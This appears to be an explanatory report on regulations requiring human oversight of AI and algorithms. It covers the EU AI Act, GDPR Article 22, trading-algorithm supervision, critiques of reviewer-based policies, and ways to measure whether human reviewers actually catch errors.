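### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in some regulated products. An agent that pays supplier invoices is unlikely to qualify, so the duties would probably not affect the bookkeeper, but they would affect a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan.

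The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

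The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. At a bank, the provider would have to give loan officers a way to reject a recommendation, while the bank would choose the officers and decide how many applications each handles in a day, a number that neither article limits.

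Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For instance, the deployer largely determines workload and deadlines. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

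Experiments also give reason to doubt that awareness is enough. When Bahner and colleagues trained students to use an automated aid, practice with missed alarms prevented far more omission errors at the first missed alarm than a warning that the aid could fail did. A provider could meet its duty under Article 14 by offering this kind of practice, but the article doesn't clearly rule out meeting it with just a paragraph in the manual.

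The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. Requiring separate verification makes sense because in Skitka's study, pairs who shared one simulator did not catch significantly more of an automated aid's errors than individuals did.

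### When the duties begin

No firm has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* sets the new dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms them.

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
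|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems could last for years. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design.

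The July regulation also weakened an existing duty. Firms previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. A firm can make such decisions if, for example, the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

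The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, explains that regulators do not accept a token human review as enough to make a decision no longer "solely" automated. If they did, a firm could avoid the article on solely automated decisions by paying someone to approve every refusal. The reviewer must know enough to judge the case on all its facts and be allowed to reverse the outcome.

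The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A loan officer's deference to the score can therefore change the legal status of a decision, because a court may treat the score itself as the decision.

An officer who nearly always agrees with the score may still be careful, as may a developer who approves nearly every permission prompt. To tell, a regulator would need to know what the officer does when the score is wrong.

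### Monitoring trading algorithms

Trading algorithms send orders too fast for anyone to approve each one, so the rules for them require supervision instead. The EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the standard calls kill functionality. The UK kept these requirements in its own law when it left the EU.

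The standard also requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they reach the market. These limits work even when nobody is watching, which makes the standard easier to defend than a rule that relies on a reviewer alone. The human oversight still depends on someone responding to alerts and realising when a kill function is needed. At Citigroup, which British regulators fined over its trading controls, the alerts came within seconds and nobody escalated them.

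### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. The first is that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way the policies require. The second is that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by promising that a person will check the output. Agencies and the companies that sell them software can then avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

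Whether such a policy does harm overall depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose caseworkers make 60 mistakes in 1,000 cases without an algorithm. An algorithm makes 100, and a reviewer catches 30 of them, which leaves 70. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewer prevents 30 mistakes. If it adopted the algorithm only because the promise of a reviewer reassured the public, the policy adds 10 mistakes. Green's second argument is therefore strongest where a doubtful system would not have been approved without a reviewer.

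The first argument is too sweeping if it means that no human reviewer can do the job. In the experiments on permission prompts, people blocked a much larger share of an agent's bad actions when the prompts were few and in plain language. They still made many errors, but a law that treats both kinds of prompting as equivalent does not account for the improvement.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works, then get approval through a democratic public review. Walter (2023), discussing a draft of the AI Act, similarly argues that firms and agencies should use human monitors only where the monitors have been shown to prevent harm. Walter cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and others, in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

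A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analysed several well-known accidents and their media coverage, and described how people can hold someone responsible who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

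A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge the company. The National Transportation Safety Board also put the operator's inattention first in its finding of probable cause, but it listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, including inadequate measures against operators' automation complacency. The blame on the operator was partly deserved, because watching the road could have prevented the crash, but Uber had designed a job in which such a lapse was likely.

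A legal duty to name an overseer could create more jobs in which reviewers are held responsible for mistakes but don't control their workload. If a manager expects a loan officer to decide 300 applications a day, the officer's name will be on each wrong refusal, but the record may not mention the manager's target.

### What a reviewer can still do

Reviewers do catch some errors outside the laboratory. Green describes staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen reports of child abuse and neglect using an algorithm's risk score. They overrode many of the wrong scores. They could also read the report itself and compare the score with it.

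Reviewers may be even more useful when they hear appeals. Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 applications and gets one in 200 wrong. If half of the 50 people wrongly decided against appeal, and 1% of the other applicants do too, the reviewer gets about 125 appeals, of which 25 are justified. The error rate is then 20% among the cases the reviewer sees, compared with 0.5% among all decisions, and each applicant has a reason to point out what went wrong. People find errors more easily under those conditions than in a long series of decisions that are almost all correct.

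But appeals come too late to prevent the first harm, and they depend on people recognising that they have a case. In the credit study by Belton and colleagues, people were far less likely to challenge an unreasonable decision than one based on false data. An appeal process would not have helped with the forged invoice, because the fraudster had no reason to appeal.

Human review also gives the person affected someone who has to answer for the decision. Skitka's students were more careful when they expected to justify their decisions, so this responsibility may also improve the review. But holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and power to decide differently. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to give reviewers authority and support.

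### Whether people can approve every action

Rules that depend on a human reviewer are hard to apply to agents because agents act so often. At 90 seconds per action, a person would need 25 hours to review 1,000 actions. In a speech on June 30, 2026, Breeden told a forum of central bankers that existing financial rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that relying on a human in the loop for all of their actions is "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden was judging whether such review is practical, and cited no measurements of how well people do it.

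Breeden suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be necessary. One possibility for trading is a mechanism that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. For payments, regulators and industry still have to settle how a customer consents to many transactions at once, and who is liable when an agent makes a wrong payment. Liability would matter to the bookkeeper's firm if its agent paid a forged invoice.

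Earlier that month, on June 10, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. The Board can't impose rules on firms, so its recommendations take effect only if national authorities adopt them.

Under Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, organisations should define checkpoints that need human approval, instead of having people approve everything. These checkpoints cover high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. This focuses reviewers' attention where an error would do the most harm. But Yan's experiment showed that people who see fewer prompts don't necessarily read them better, so a regulator would still need evidence that the remaining approvals work.

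### What evidence a rule could ask for

The most direct evidence is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. A bank could add invented applications with known mistakes to its loan officers' normal work and report the team's overall result. The test would need to cover different kinds of error, because an officer who notices a false debt may still miss an unreasonable decision.

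The average time per case can show that some reviews were not thorough. An officer who decides 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If comparing an application with its documents takes at least three minutes, the officer can't be doing it every time. A longer average is not strong evidence that reviews were thorough, since a document can stay open on the screen unread.

A firm can also record how many of a reviewer's overrides prove correct. This shows whether the overrides improve the result, but not what the reviewer missed. If a system makes 50 mistakes and the reviewer corrects only the ten most obvious, every override is right but 40 mistakes remain. To estimate how many were missed, the firm would also have to recheck a sample of the recommendations that the reviewer accepted.

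Green found that none of the 41 policies required testing whether people could perform the oversight, and called for agencies to run such tests before using an algorithm and to track overrides afterwards. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't set a detection rate they must meet. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls defining a clear standard for effective oversight an unsolved problem. The logs that deployers must keep could show time per case and overrides, but only if the system records what the reviewer did.

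Without such a standard, firms may offer weak evidence of oversight. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that need to document their human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show that a reviewer exists and has authority, but not whether the reviewer catches problems. The July regulation provides for European Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could call for stronger evidence.

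*The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require reviewers to show they can override the system, and that firms should give them regular practice working without it. Similarly, EU aviation security rules already require X-ray screeners to undergo regular training and testing in recognising threats, for which airports can use threat image projection.
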